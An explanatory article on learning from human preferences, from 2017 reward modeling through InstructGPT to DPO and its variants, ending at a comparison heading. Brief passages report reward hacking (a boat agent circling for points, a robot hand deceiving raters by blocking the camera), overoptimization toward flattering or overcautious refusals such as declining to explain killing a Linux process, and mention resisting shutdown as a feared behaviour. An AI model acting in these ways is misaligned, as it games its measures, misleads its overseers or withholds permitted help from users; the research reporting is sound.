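# Direct preference optimization, verifiable rewards and the place of learned reward models

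## What was the reward-modeling bet?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes its behavior to get more of it. This works well for board games, where a program can determine who won. For most of what people want from a computer, nobody can write a program that computes the right reward. Reward modeling is one way around that. People compare two of the system's attempts and say which is better. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the system then trains to produce attempts that the reward model predicts people will prefer.

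Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the method on video games and simulated robots in 2017. By 2022 OpenAI was using it, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to turn raw language models into assistants that follow instructions. The reward-modeling bet was the hope, held by some of the same researchers, that the method would also get AI systems far more capable than those of the time to do what their users intend. Since 2023 two newer techniques have let developers skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model directly on comparisons between responses, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) takes its reward from a program or procedure that checks the answer. Whether the bet has shrunk or is only being pursued by different methods depends on how it is defined.

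### Rewards that people cannot write down

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players score points by hitting targets along the route, and the researchers had assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

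The training had worked correctly, since the agent maximized the score it received. But that score was only a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designers wanted. Researchers use the term reward hacking for cases like this, where an agent earns a high reward by exploiting a flaw in how the reward is calculated, without doing what the designers intended.

Someone could patch the score of a boat race, but for other goals it is hard to write even a plausible first version of the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. Its reward would have to be a function of its sensor readings, and it is not clear which function. A person could demonstrate the task for the robot to copy, but not if the robot has many joints and a body very different from a human's.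 A person could also watch and give the rewards directly, but would have to do so for the hundreds or thousands of hours of practice these systems need.

Their solution was to have people judge a small sample and train a network to generalize from it. Three processes ran at the same time. The policy, which chooses the system's actions, was trained to maximize the reward model's predictions. The software picked pairs of one- to two-second clips of the policy's behavior and showed them to a person, who chose the better clip, called a tie or declined to compare. It also kept refitting the reward model to all the choices so far. The researchers asked for comparisons because people were far more consistent at comparing clips than at giving them absolute scores.

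To turn choices into scores they used a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

Here $P(1 \succ 2)$ is the probability that a person prefers the first item to the second, $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the items' scores, $e$ is the base of natural logarithms, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, the probability is one half. It rises to about 73 percent if the first item scores 1 point higher, and to about 95 percent if it scores 3 points higher. Christiano and colleagues compared this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who wins.

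The formula's predictions depend only on the difference between the two scores. Adding the same amount to both leaves every prediction unchanged, so a single score means nothing by itself, a property DPO later used. There is also no deep reason to think that human judgment follows the formula. In *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF, Lambert calls it a useful approximation that worked early on and stuck. The 2017 team already had to adjust it slightly by assuming that raters answer at random 10 percent of the time, because people make mistakes even when one clip is plainly better.

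With feedback on less than 1 percent of the agent's practice, the method learned much of what ordinary reinforcement learning could learn from the true reward. On simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons were nearly enough to match ordinary reinforcement learning. Seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 comparisons. Human feedback failed to get the agent past the first level of Q\*bert, but it beat ordinary reinforcement learning at the driving game Enduro, where raters gave credit for any progress toward passing a car. The best-known result was a backflip, which is easier to recognize than to define. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), reports that the backflip took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. The researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, which produced a less elegant flip.

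Two failures from the same experiments matter for later work. When the team collected all the comparisons at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without ever scoring any, and kept up the same volley indefinitely. Its reward model had captured only part of the goal, and no new feedback arrived to correct it. In the other failure, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object moved between the camera and the object instead, and the people watching took this for a grasp. The reward model had learned its raters' judgments well enough, but those judgments were wrong. More data of the same kind would have fixed the first problem but not the second, which went away only after the researchers drew lines in the scene to help people see depth.

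### From an experiment to a research program

A year later, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed to build on this basis a general solution to the problem of creating agents that behave as their users intend. They would separate learning *what* to achieve, which the reward model does, from learning *how* to achieve it, which the policy does.

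Leike and colleagues expected that separating the reward model from the agent's learning algorithm would let developers test the reward model on feedback it had not seen, and so know what the agent was optimizing for. Developers could also switch to a stronger learning algorithm without having to specify the goal again. Users would only have to judge outcomes, not work out which earlier actions had caused them. Leike and colleagues also argued that, with the right reward model, a whole class of feared behaviors should disappear, including resisting shutdown and cheating when unsupervised, because users dislike those behaviors and the reward model would have learned that.

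The reward-modeling bet rests on two assumptions. The first is that a network can learn users' intentions accurately enough. Leike and colleagues thought this reasonable because networks had already learned other fuzzy concepts, such as the difference between a cat and a dog. The second is that for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. They acknowledged exceptions such as yes-or-no questions, where checking an answer can be as hard as finding it. But they thought the assumption held even there if the user also asked for an explanation.

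The most speculative part of the plan, recursive reward modeling, also depends on the second assumption. It is meant for tasks that people cannot judge unaided. If the task is to write a fantasy novel, for example, reading whole novels to provide a reward would be too slow. So the user first trains simpler assistants, by ordinary reward modeling, to summarize a plot, check the grammar or assess how the prose flows, and then judges novels with their help. The trained novel-writing agent might in turn help to judge something harder. At each level, the user does a smaller share of the evaluation and the assistants do more. Leike and colleagues left open whether small errors at one level grow at the next. They also warned that if the evaluation leaves out some aspect of the task, the next agent may change that aspect in any direction.

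They did not oversell it. Reward hacking was "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling", success was not guaranteed, and they put aside the question of whose preferences an agent should serve. But they thought it the most promising direction available, which is why "bet" is a fair word. It has four parts, and each can fail or survive without the others:

- **A.** People's comparisons are the source of information about what people want.
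- **B.** A separate learned model stores that information and can score answers no person has seen.
- **C.** The system trains by reinforcement learning against that score.
- **D.** With help from AI, the method extends to tasks that people cannot judge unaided.

In 2018 A, B and C had the robots and the Atari games behind them. D had an argument. (Leike and colleagues would have accepted demonstrations and other kinds of feedback as well, so A is a little narrower than their version, but comparisons are what the field went on to use.)

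### The three steps of InstructGPT

The method moved to language models soon afterwards. A language model is first pretrained on text, now trillions of words and word fragments, to predict what comes next. This gives it knowledge and fluency but doesn't teach it to answer questions. Lambert's *Lecture 1*, from the same course, shows a pretrained model completing a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model gives the right name, then starts writing about the governor of Florida.

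For a language model, the policy is the model itself, treated as a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt. A preference pair is two answers to the same prompt, with a label saying which is better. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) got good results on simple style tasks from only 5,000 comparisons. Summarizing took 60,000, and the resulting models mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Raters liked the copies, possibly because they were relying on simple heuristics, which would make this the same problem as the robot hand. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) applied the same training loop to summaries of Reddit posts.

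*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) then introduced InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained with a recipe that became standard.

The first step is supervised fine-tuning. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the model trained on them, using some 13,000 prompts.

The second step fits the reward model. For each of 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers, and a ranking of nine yields 36 preference pairs. The reward model was a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 network with its last layer changed to output a single number. It learned by minimizing this loss:

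$$L(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The prompt is $x$, the preferred answer is $y_w$ and the rejected one is $y_l$ (for winner and loser). $D$ is the collection of preference pairs, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over them, and $r_\phi(x,y)$ is the score that the reward model, with parameters $\phi$, gives to answer $y$. The part inside the logarithm is the Bradley-Terry probability that a person picks $y_w$. A pair adds about 0.05 to the loss when the reward model gives this choice a probability of 95 percent and about 3 when it gives 5 percent, so training corrects confident mistakes most strongly.

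The third step is reinforcement learning, with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). The policy answers prompts from a further set of 31,000, with no human labels, and the reward model scores each answer. One prompt, one answer and one reward make up a whole episode, so this is a much shorter game than Pong. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the work that introduced DPO, write the goal of this step as follows (the notation here differs slightly):

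$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here the prompts $x$ are drawn from $D$, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and $y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)$ means that the answer is sampled from the policy. The first term is the expected reward. The second penalizes the policy for drifting from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from the first step. It measures drift with the Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, which is the average, over the policy's own answers, of how much higher each answer's log probability is under the policy than under the reference model. The divergence is zero when the two models agree exactly. The number $\beta$ sets how strong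 this penalty is.

Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model can go wrong on unfamiliar text, so the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate. It also stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring reply. In principle, developers could collect fresh comparisons as the policy changes, and the Pong result was a reason to do so. Ouyang and colleagues did a little of this, but most of their comparisons came from the supervised models.

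The recipe worked by the measure Ouyang and colleagues cared about. Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both had 175 billion, they preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time. The reward model's accuracy is more telling for part B. It predicted the choices of people outside its training group 69.6 percent of the time, against 72.4 percent for people inside it. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73 percent of the time, so the reward model had little room to improve. On part A, Ouyang and colleagues claimed only to have aligned the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and not to human values at large. The recipe included nothing that corresponded to part D.

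### Overoptimization

Overoptimization begins when further training against a reward model keeps raising the scores it gives to answers while their true quality falls. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the standard treatment of overoptimization. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) still starts from the same framing of Bradley-Terry preferences, an imperfect learned reward and a limit on drift from a reference model. Familiar symptoms in chatbots include answers that get longer or more flattering because such answers score higher. Lambert also mentions models that refuse to explain how to kill a Linux process.

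## How does direct preference optimization train on preferences without a separate reward model?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on the preference pairs that would otherwise train a reward model, and it uses neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning. This works because of the penalty for drifting from the reference model. With that penalty, each reward function has exactly one best policy, and one can recover the reward function from that policy, apart from a constant for each prompt. A developer can therefore fit the policy directly to the preference pairs, instead of fitting a reward model and then searching for the policy that scores best on it.

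Rafailov and colleagues wanted to avoid the third step of the InstructGPT recipe, which trains the policy with PPO. PPO is often unstable, and it is slow because the policy has to generate new answers throughout training. It also takes a lot of memory, because it needs a critic, a network that estimates how much reward to expect, on top of the policy, the reference model and the reward model (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*). DPO needs only the policy, the reference model and a file of preference pairs.

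### From the reward to the policy and back

The derivation starts from the RLHF objective, the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence from the reference model. For one prompt $x$ and any reward function $r$, it is

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

where the sum runs over every possible answer $y$. Suppose that $\pi$ can be any probability distribution at all, including ones that no actual network could represent. The best one is then

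$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

In words: take the reference model's probability for each answer, multiply it by a factor that grows with the answer's reward, and divide by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to 1. To see that no other policy does better, solve the equation for $r(x,y)$ and put the result into $J$. Most of the terms cancel, which leaves

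$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$ and negative otherwise.

The number $\beta$ sets how far a given reward moves the policy away from the reference model. If one answer scores 0.1 higher than another and $\beta$ is 0.1, the gap multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer over the other by $e$, about 2.7. If $\beta$ is 1, the same gap raises those odds by only about 10 percent.

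Researchers knew this result before DPO, but they could not use it directly because nobody can compute $Z(x)$. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes) allows about $10^{470}$ different answers of 100 tokens, and $Z(x)$ has a term for each. Rafailov and colleagues took logarithms and rearranged the formula to give the reward in terms of the policy:

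$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The unknown $Z(x)$ is still there. But the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, and the two answers in a preference pair share a prompt. Both scores contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, so it drops out, and grouping the remaining terms by model gives

$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

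What remains is the probability of two particular texts under two language models, which is easy to compute: multiply the probabilities of a text's tokens together. Nobody has the best policy $\pi^*$ yet, so DPO puts the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in its place and adjusts $\theta$ to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big],\qquad \hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

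The implicit reward $\hat r_\theta$ is positive for answers that are more likely under the model being trained than under the reference model, and negative for answers that are less likely. Apart from using this implicit reward in place of a separate model's score, the formula is the loss that RLHF uses to train a reward model.

The gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the parameters, shows what happens to each pair:

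$$\nabla_\theta L_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The part in the right-hand brackets raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor in front is a weight equal to the probability that the implicit reward currently gives to the wrong choice. The weight is about 0.05 if the policy ranks a pair correctly by 3 points, so the pair has little further effect, and about 0.95 if the policy ranks it wrongly by 3 points.

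This weight matters a great deal in practice. Rafailov and colleagues also tried raising the probability of preferred answers and lowering that of rejected ones without it. On the summarization task, the model wrote the word "when" dozens of times in a row.

For each pair of answers, a training step needs the log probability of both answers under the policy and under the reference model. The reference model never changes, so a developer can compute its log probabilities in advance. Ideally, the reference model also wrote the answers that people compared. Public datasets often come without the model that wrote them, and in those cases Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned a model on only the preferred answers and used that as the reference. The policy generates no answers during training, so DPO depends on the quality and coverage of its dataset and may inherit the dataset's biases (*Deep Reinforcement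 Learning*, 2026).

### One pair, worked through

Take a single pair and set $\beta$ to 0.1, the default of Rafailov and colleagues. Partway through training, the log probabilities might look like this:

| | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability under the reference model | −20 | −18 |
| Log probability under the policy | −19 | −21 |
| Change | +1 | −3 |
| Implicit reward | 0.1 | −0.3 |

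The reference model was about 7 times more likely to write the rejected answer than the preferred one ($e^2\approx 7.4$), and the policy is now about 7 times more likely to write the preferred one. The implicit rewards differ by 0.4, so the modeled probability that a person prefers that answer is $\sigma(0.4)\approx 0.60$. The loss is $-\log 0.60\approx 0.51$, and the weight on the next update is about 0.40. At the start of training, the policy was identical to the reference model, so both implicit rewards were zero, the probability was one half and the loss was 0.69.

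Suppose another developer trains a separate reward model on the same pair, and it scores the preferred answer 0.1 and the rejected answer −0.3. The difference is again 0.4, so the probability is again 0.60 and the loss 0.51. A reward model that scored them 5.1 and 4.7 would have the same loss.

Updating a reward model changes the scores it gives to the answers being compared, which affects the language model only later, through reinforcement learning, whereas a DPO update changes how likely the language model is to write those answers.

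### The reward is still there

One might suspect that DPO pays for its simplicity by limiting the rewards it can represent. Theorem 1 of Rafailov and colleagues rules this out. It assumes that $\beta$ is positive and that the reference model gives every answer a probability above zero, however small. Then for every reward function $r$ there is some model $\pi$ for which

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}=r(x,y)+f(x)$$

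where $f(x)$ depends on the prompt and not on the answer. Two reward functions that differ only by such an $f(x)$ predict the same preferences and have the same best policy, so for these purposes they are the same reward.

To prove this, let $\pi$ be the best policy for $r$. The rearranged formula above then gives this equation, with $f(x)=-\beta\log Z(x)$. Rafailov and colleagues also show that in each family of equivalent rewards, only the one with $Z(x)=1$ can take this form.

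For example, suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, with rewards of 1 and 0. The reference model gives each a probability of one half, and $\beta$ is 1. The best policy gives them probabilities of about 0.73 and 0.27. The implicit rewards are then $\log(0.73/0.5)\approx 0.38$ and $\log(0.27/0.5)\approx -0.62$. Both are 0.62 lower than the original rewards, so the difference between them is still 1.

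DPO still learns a reward, but expresses it through the policy. The subtitle of the DPO paper, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*, is close to literally true. Given a policy trained with DPO and its reference model, anyone can score any answer to any prompt, including answers that no person has compared, by subtracting the reference model's log probability for the answer from the policy's. The code that Rafailov and colleagues published returns these rewards alongside the loss. In terms of the reward-modeling bet, DPO keeps part A (people's comparisons as the source of information), merges part B (the separate learned model that stores that information) into the policy, and drops part C (reinforcement learning against a score).

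The theorem describes which rewards a policy could express if it could be any distribution. It does not guarantee that DPO and RLHF will reach the same policy from the same finite dataset, and there are reasons to expect they won't. A separate reward model can differ in size from the policy and make different mistakes on unfamiliar text. RLHF also uses the reward model to score new answers to prompts that nobody has labeled. DPO's implicit reward could in principle score such answers, but the basic method trains only on the labeled pairs.

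### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO in 2023 on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

The most controlled experiment in the DPO paper was a sentiment task, in which GPT-2-large, a small OpenAI model, had to continue the first few words of a movie review in a positive tone. An existing sentiment classifier supplied both the preferences and the true reward, so the paper could plot how much reward each method earned against how far it drifted from the reference model. DPO earned more than PPO at every level of drift, even when PPO trained on the true reward instead of a learned one. The two methods have the same objective, and PPO fell short even with a perfect reward, so the shortfall must have come from the optimization, and the result is weak evidence against reward models.

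The summarization experiment used Reddit posts, human comparisons that OpenAI had collected for its own work on summaries, and GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 judged each summary against one that a person had written. DPO won about 61 percent of these comparisons and PPO 57 percent, both at a sampling temperature of zero, where a model always picks its most likely next token. At higher temperatures, where the choice is more random, PPO's results could fall to the level of the GPT-J model it started from, while DPO's held up much better. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO won 36 percent and PPO 26 percent.

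The dialogue task used a 2.8-billion-parameter model and 170,000 conversations published by Anthropic. DPO's answers were better than the ones people had preferred in the dataset. The experiment lacked a proper PPO comparison because the publicly available PPO model tested did no better than the base model. The comparison was instead with "best of 128", which generates 128 answers and keeps the one a reward model scores highest. DPO did as well or better, using a small fraction of the computation per answer.

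GPT-4 had judged most of these results, so the researchers also asked people. In 272 responses, people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58 percent of the time, with a margin of error of about 6 points either way. They agreed with GPT-4 about as often as with each other. GPT-4's verdict depended on its instructions. It chose DPO's summaries 47 percent of the time when asked only which summary covered the important points better, and 54 percent when also asked to consider concision.

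These experiments showed that DPO, a much simpler method, could match PPO as an academic group could run it on small models. They could not show whether DPO would match a well-tuned PPO at a large laboratory, or how it would behave on models many times larger. Rafailov and colleagues themselves asked how DPO policies would generalize compared with policies trained on an explicit reward, whether DPO could make good use of unlabeled prompts, and what overoptimization would look like without a reward model to exploit. They wondered whether a slight drop in DPO's win rate late in training on the dialogue task was an example of overoptimization.

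### Variants of the loss

Other methods from the same period as DPO also tried to avoid reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues describe SLiC-HF, which raises the log probability of the preferred answer until it exceeds that of the rejected one by a fixed margin, with no reference model in the formula. RRHF trains on rankings of several answers but still uses a reward model to rank them. Most later work started from DPO, and many of its successors change one part of its loss.

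The best-known variants are identity preference optimization (IPO), Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) and simple preference optimization (SimPO). *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) classes all four as offline methods, meaning they train on answers collected beforehand. *A-IPO* (2025) is one of the newer proposals.

In the table, $\rho(y)$ is the log ratio $\log[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)]$, so the implicit reward is $\beta\rho$. The gap $h$ is $\rho(y_w)-\rho(y_l)$, which is 4 in the worked example. $\ell(y)$ is the policy's average log probability per token, and $o(y)$ is the odds $p/(1-p)$ for $p=e^{\ell(y)}$.

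| Method | Loss for one example | Data it needs | What it drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta h)$ | Preference pairs | The separate reward model |
| IPO | $\left(h-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$ | Preference pairs | Also the Bradley-Terry assumption |
| KTO | $1-\sigma(\beta(\rho-z_0))$ for a good answer, $1-\sigma(\beta(z_0-\rho))$ for a bad one | Single answers labeled good or bad | Also the pairs, and Bradley-Terry with them |
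| ORPO | $-\ell(y_w)-\lambda\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{o(y_w)}{o(y_l)}\right)$ | Preference pairs | Also the reference model and the separate fine-tuning stage |
| SimPO | $-\log\sigma\big(\beta[\ell(y_w)-\ell(y_l)]-\gamma\big)$ | Preference pairs | Also the reference model |
| A-IPO | $-\log\sigma\big(\beta h+\lambda[s(y_w)-s(y_l)]\big)$ | Preference pairs and an inferred intent for each prompt | Also the assumption that the log ratio holds the whole reward |

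IPO addresses the case where everyone prefers the same answer. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, pointed out that the preference probability is then 1, which the Bradley-Terry formula reaches only when the gap between the scores is infinite. DPO's best policy therefore gives the losing answer a probability of zero, whatever the value of $\beta$, so the penalty for drift has no effect. Real datasets contain many such pairs. Even if people would split 80 to 20 over two answers, the data will often look unanimous when a researcher has asked only one or two of them.

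Ordinary RLHF suffers less from this because it uses a separate reward model. The reward model is trained on the same unanimous pairs, so its ideal scores are infinite too. In practice its scores stay moderate, partly because developers regularize it, which means limiting how closely it fits the data. With moderate scores, the penalty for drift still affects the policy. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

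IPO restores some of it with a squared loss that moves the gap $h$ toward a finite target, $1/(2\tau)$, where $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty, as $\beta$ does in DPO. With $\tau$ at 0.1, the target is 5. The pair in the worked example has a gap of 4, so IPO would widen it a little, and would narrow it if it went past 5. DPO would still widen a gap of 5, with a weight of 0.38.

In the simplest example, there are two possible answers, the reference model gives each a probability of 50 percent, and people always prefer the first. DPO ends up giving the first answer a probability of 100 percent, whatever the penalty strength $\tau$. IPO gives it about 99 percent when $\tau$ is 0.1, 62 percent when $\tau$ is 1 and 51 percent when $\tau$ is 10. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues confirmed this behavior only in toy problems with a handful of possible answers, and left language models to later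 work. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends IPO when the preference data are noisy or when training will pass over them more than once. In TRL, Hugging Face's open-source training library, switching from DPO to IPO mostly means changing one setting.

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) proposed *KTO*, which trains on single answers labeled good or bad instead of pairs. They argued that comparisons are scarce and expensive, while these labels are easier to collect. Their method borrows from prospect theory, in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described how people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and mind losses more. In KTO the reference point is $z_0$, the policy's average drift from the reference model.

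If training makes a good answer likelier in some crude way that also pushes the policy away from the reference model in general, $z_0$ rises as well and the loss hardly improves. Computing $z_0$ exactly would mean sampling from the policy, so in practice the software matches prompts with answers to other prompts in the same batch and averages the log ratios of these mismatched pairs. For the worked example, with $z_0$ at zero and $\beta$ at 0.1, the good answer has a loss of 0.475 and the bad one 0.426. Each counts separately, so either could be missing. (Developers can also weight good and bad answers differently, which the table leaves out.)

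KTO is also less sensitive than DPO to mislabeled data. DPO gives the largest weight to pairs that the policy confidently ranks against the label, even if the label is wrong. In KTO, an answer whose log ratio is far from $z_0$ in either direction has almost no effect on training, which can also make it ignore hard examples that are labeled correctly.

Contradictory labels can also cause problems for DPO. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer answer A and 40 percent prefer B. With $\beta$ at 0.1, DPO's best policy multiplies the odds of A over B by about 58 compared with the reference model. If the reference model favored B by a larger factor, the policy will still be more likely to produce B. KTO's best policy, in its default setting, produces A.

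KTO matched or beat DPO in tests on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, judged mainly by GPT-4. One model solved 53.5 percent of GSM8K's grade-school math problems after KTO and 40.0 percent after DPO. It still solved 50.0 percent when KTO used only one answer from each pair, which halved the data. On another model, KTO still did better than DPO after Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded up to 90 percent of the good answers.

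They also trained models with a simplified, offline form of PPO that gave every preferred answer a reward of +1 and every rejected one −1, instead of learning rewards. This did as well as DPO on models up to 13 billion parameters but much worse at 30 billion, the largest size. The result is weaker evidence against learned rewards than it looks, because up to 7 billion parameters none of the preference methods improved much on plain supervised fine-tuning.

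ORPO came out of a side effect of supervised fine-tuning, the stage that usually precedes DPO. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned a small model on preferred answers only. The model learned to write dialogue in general, both good and bad, so the log probability of the rejected answers rose too, and some became more likely than the preferred ones.

ORPO therefore does both jobs at once. The first term of its loss is the ordinary supervised loss, which raises the probability of the preferred answer. The second is a small penalty that depends on the ratio of the two answers' odds. If both answers in the worked example are 20 tokens long, their average log probabilities per token under the policy are −0.95 and −1.05, and their odds are about 0.63 and 0.54. With $\lambda$ at 0.2, one of the values Hong and colleagues used, the supervised term adds 0.95 to the loss and the penalty adds only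 about 0.12.

Hong and colleagues applied ORPO to Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, and tested it on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model. ORPO won 72 percent of the comparisons, against 51 percent for fine-tuning followed by DPO. Ethayarajh and colleagues used another model and other tests, and their ORPO model scored 36.5 percent on GSM8K, below both DPO and plain fine-tuning. Each group found its own method ahead, which is a reason not to rank the variants by their inventors' results. Ethayarajh and colleagues concluded that no single loss is best in every setting.

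DPO trains on the ratio between the policy's and the reference model's probabilities, but the finished model writes answers using the policy alone. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) aims to remove this mismatch, and an altered version of the worked example shows how large it can get. Suppose the reference model's log probabilities are −20 for the preferred answer and −12 for the rejected one, and the policy's are −19 and −15. The changes are again +1 and −3, so the implicit rewards are still 0.1 and −0.3 and the loss is still 0.51, but the policy is about 55 times more likely to write the rejected answer than the preferred one.

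*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that IPO has the same property. A policy can bring the IPO loss to zero and still be more likely to write the rejected answer than the preferred one, if the reference model favored the rejected answer strongly enough. In the altered example, with $\tau$ at 0.1, a policy with zero IPO loss would still be about 20 times more likely to write the rejected answer. Whether this is a defect depends on how much one trusts the reference model, since the objective is to stay near it.

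SimPO drops the reference model and scores an answer by the policy's own average log probability per token. It uses an average because a log probability is a sum over tokens, and each added token can only lower the total or leave it unchanged. *SLIME* (2026), which proposes a further variant, explains that dividing by length keeps the model from exploiting length to raise its reward. SimPO also subtracts a margin $\gamma$ from the difference between the two answers' scores, so the loss stays high until the preferred answer is clearly ahead.

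Meng and colleagues reported beating DPO by up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 7.5 on Arena-Hard, two benchmarks on which a language model judges the answers. In 2024 their best model also ranked first among models with under 10 billion parameters on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on the answers.

SimPO and ORPO follow the DPO derivation less closely because they drop the reference model that Theorem 1 needs. Their scores are therefore no longer the reward for which the policy being trained is optimal. ORPO's supervised term keeps the policy near the preferred answers, but nothing in SimPO's loss keeps the policy near its starting point. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as giving up some theoretical closeness for simpler code and steadier training.

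Researchers are still proposing variants of DPO. *InSPO* (2025) is one, and it also lists R-DPO, which adds an explicit penalty on length. The older losses remain in use. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026), for example, works with DPO, KTO and ORPO.

*A-IPO* guesses the user's intent from the prompt and adds to the implicit reward a score $s(y)$ for how closely an answer matches that intent. In its version of Theorem 1, the reward is DPO's implicit reward plus $\lambda s(y)$, plus a term that depends only on the prompt and the intent. This last term cancels in the Bradley-Terry difference just as $Z(x)$ did, which gives the loss in the table. The policy then has to account only for the part of people's preferences that the similarity score doesn't explain, so some of the reward is again separate from the policy, as all of it was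 in RLHF.

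## Does training without a separate reward model give worse results?

Training without a separate reward model usually gives somewhat worse results if the model trains once on a fixed set of preference pairs. In the controlled comparisons of 2024, PPO mostly beat DPO, often by a point or a few, and by a lot on hard programming problems. But PPO and DPO differ in more than the reward model. PPO trains on answers the policy has just written (on-policy data), while DPO trains on answers collected beforehand (offline data). PPO also uses a different loss, and its reward model can score answers that no person has compared. Only the last difference concerns reward models as such, and most of the experiments changed several things at once.

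### PPO against DPO

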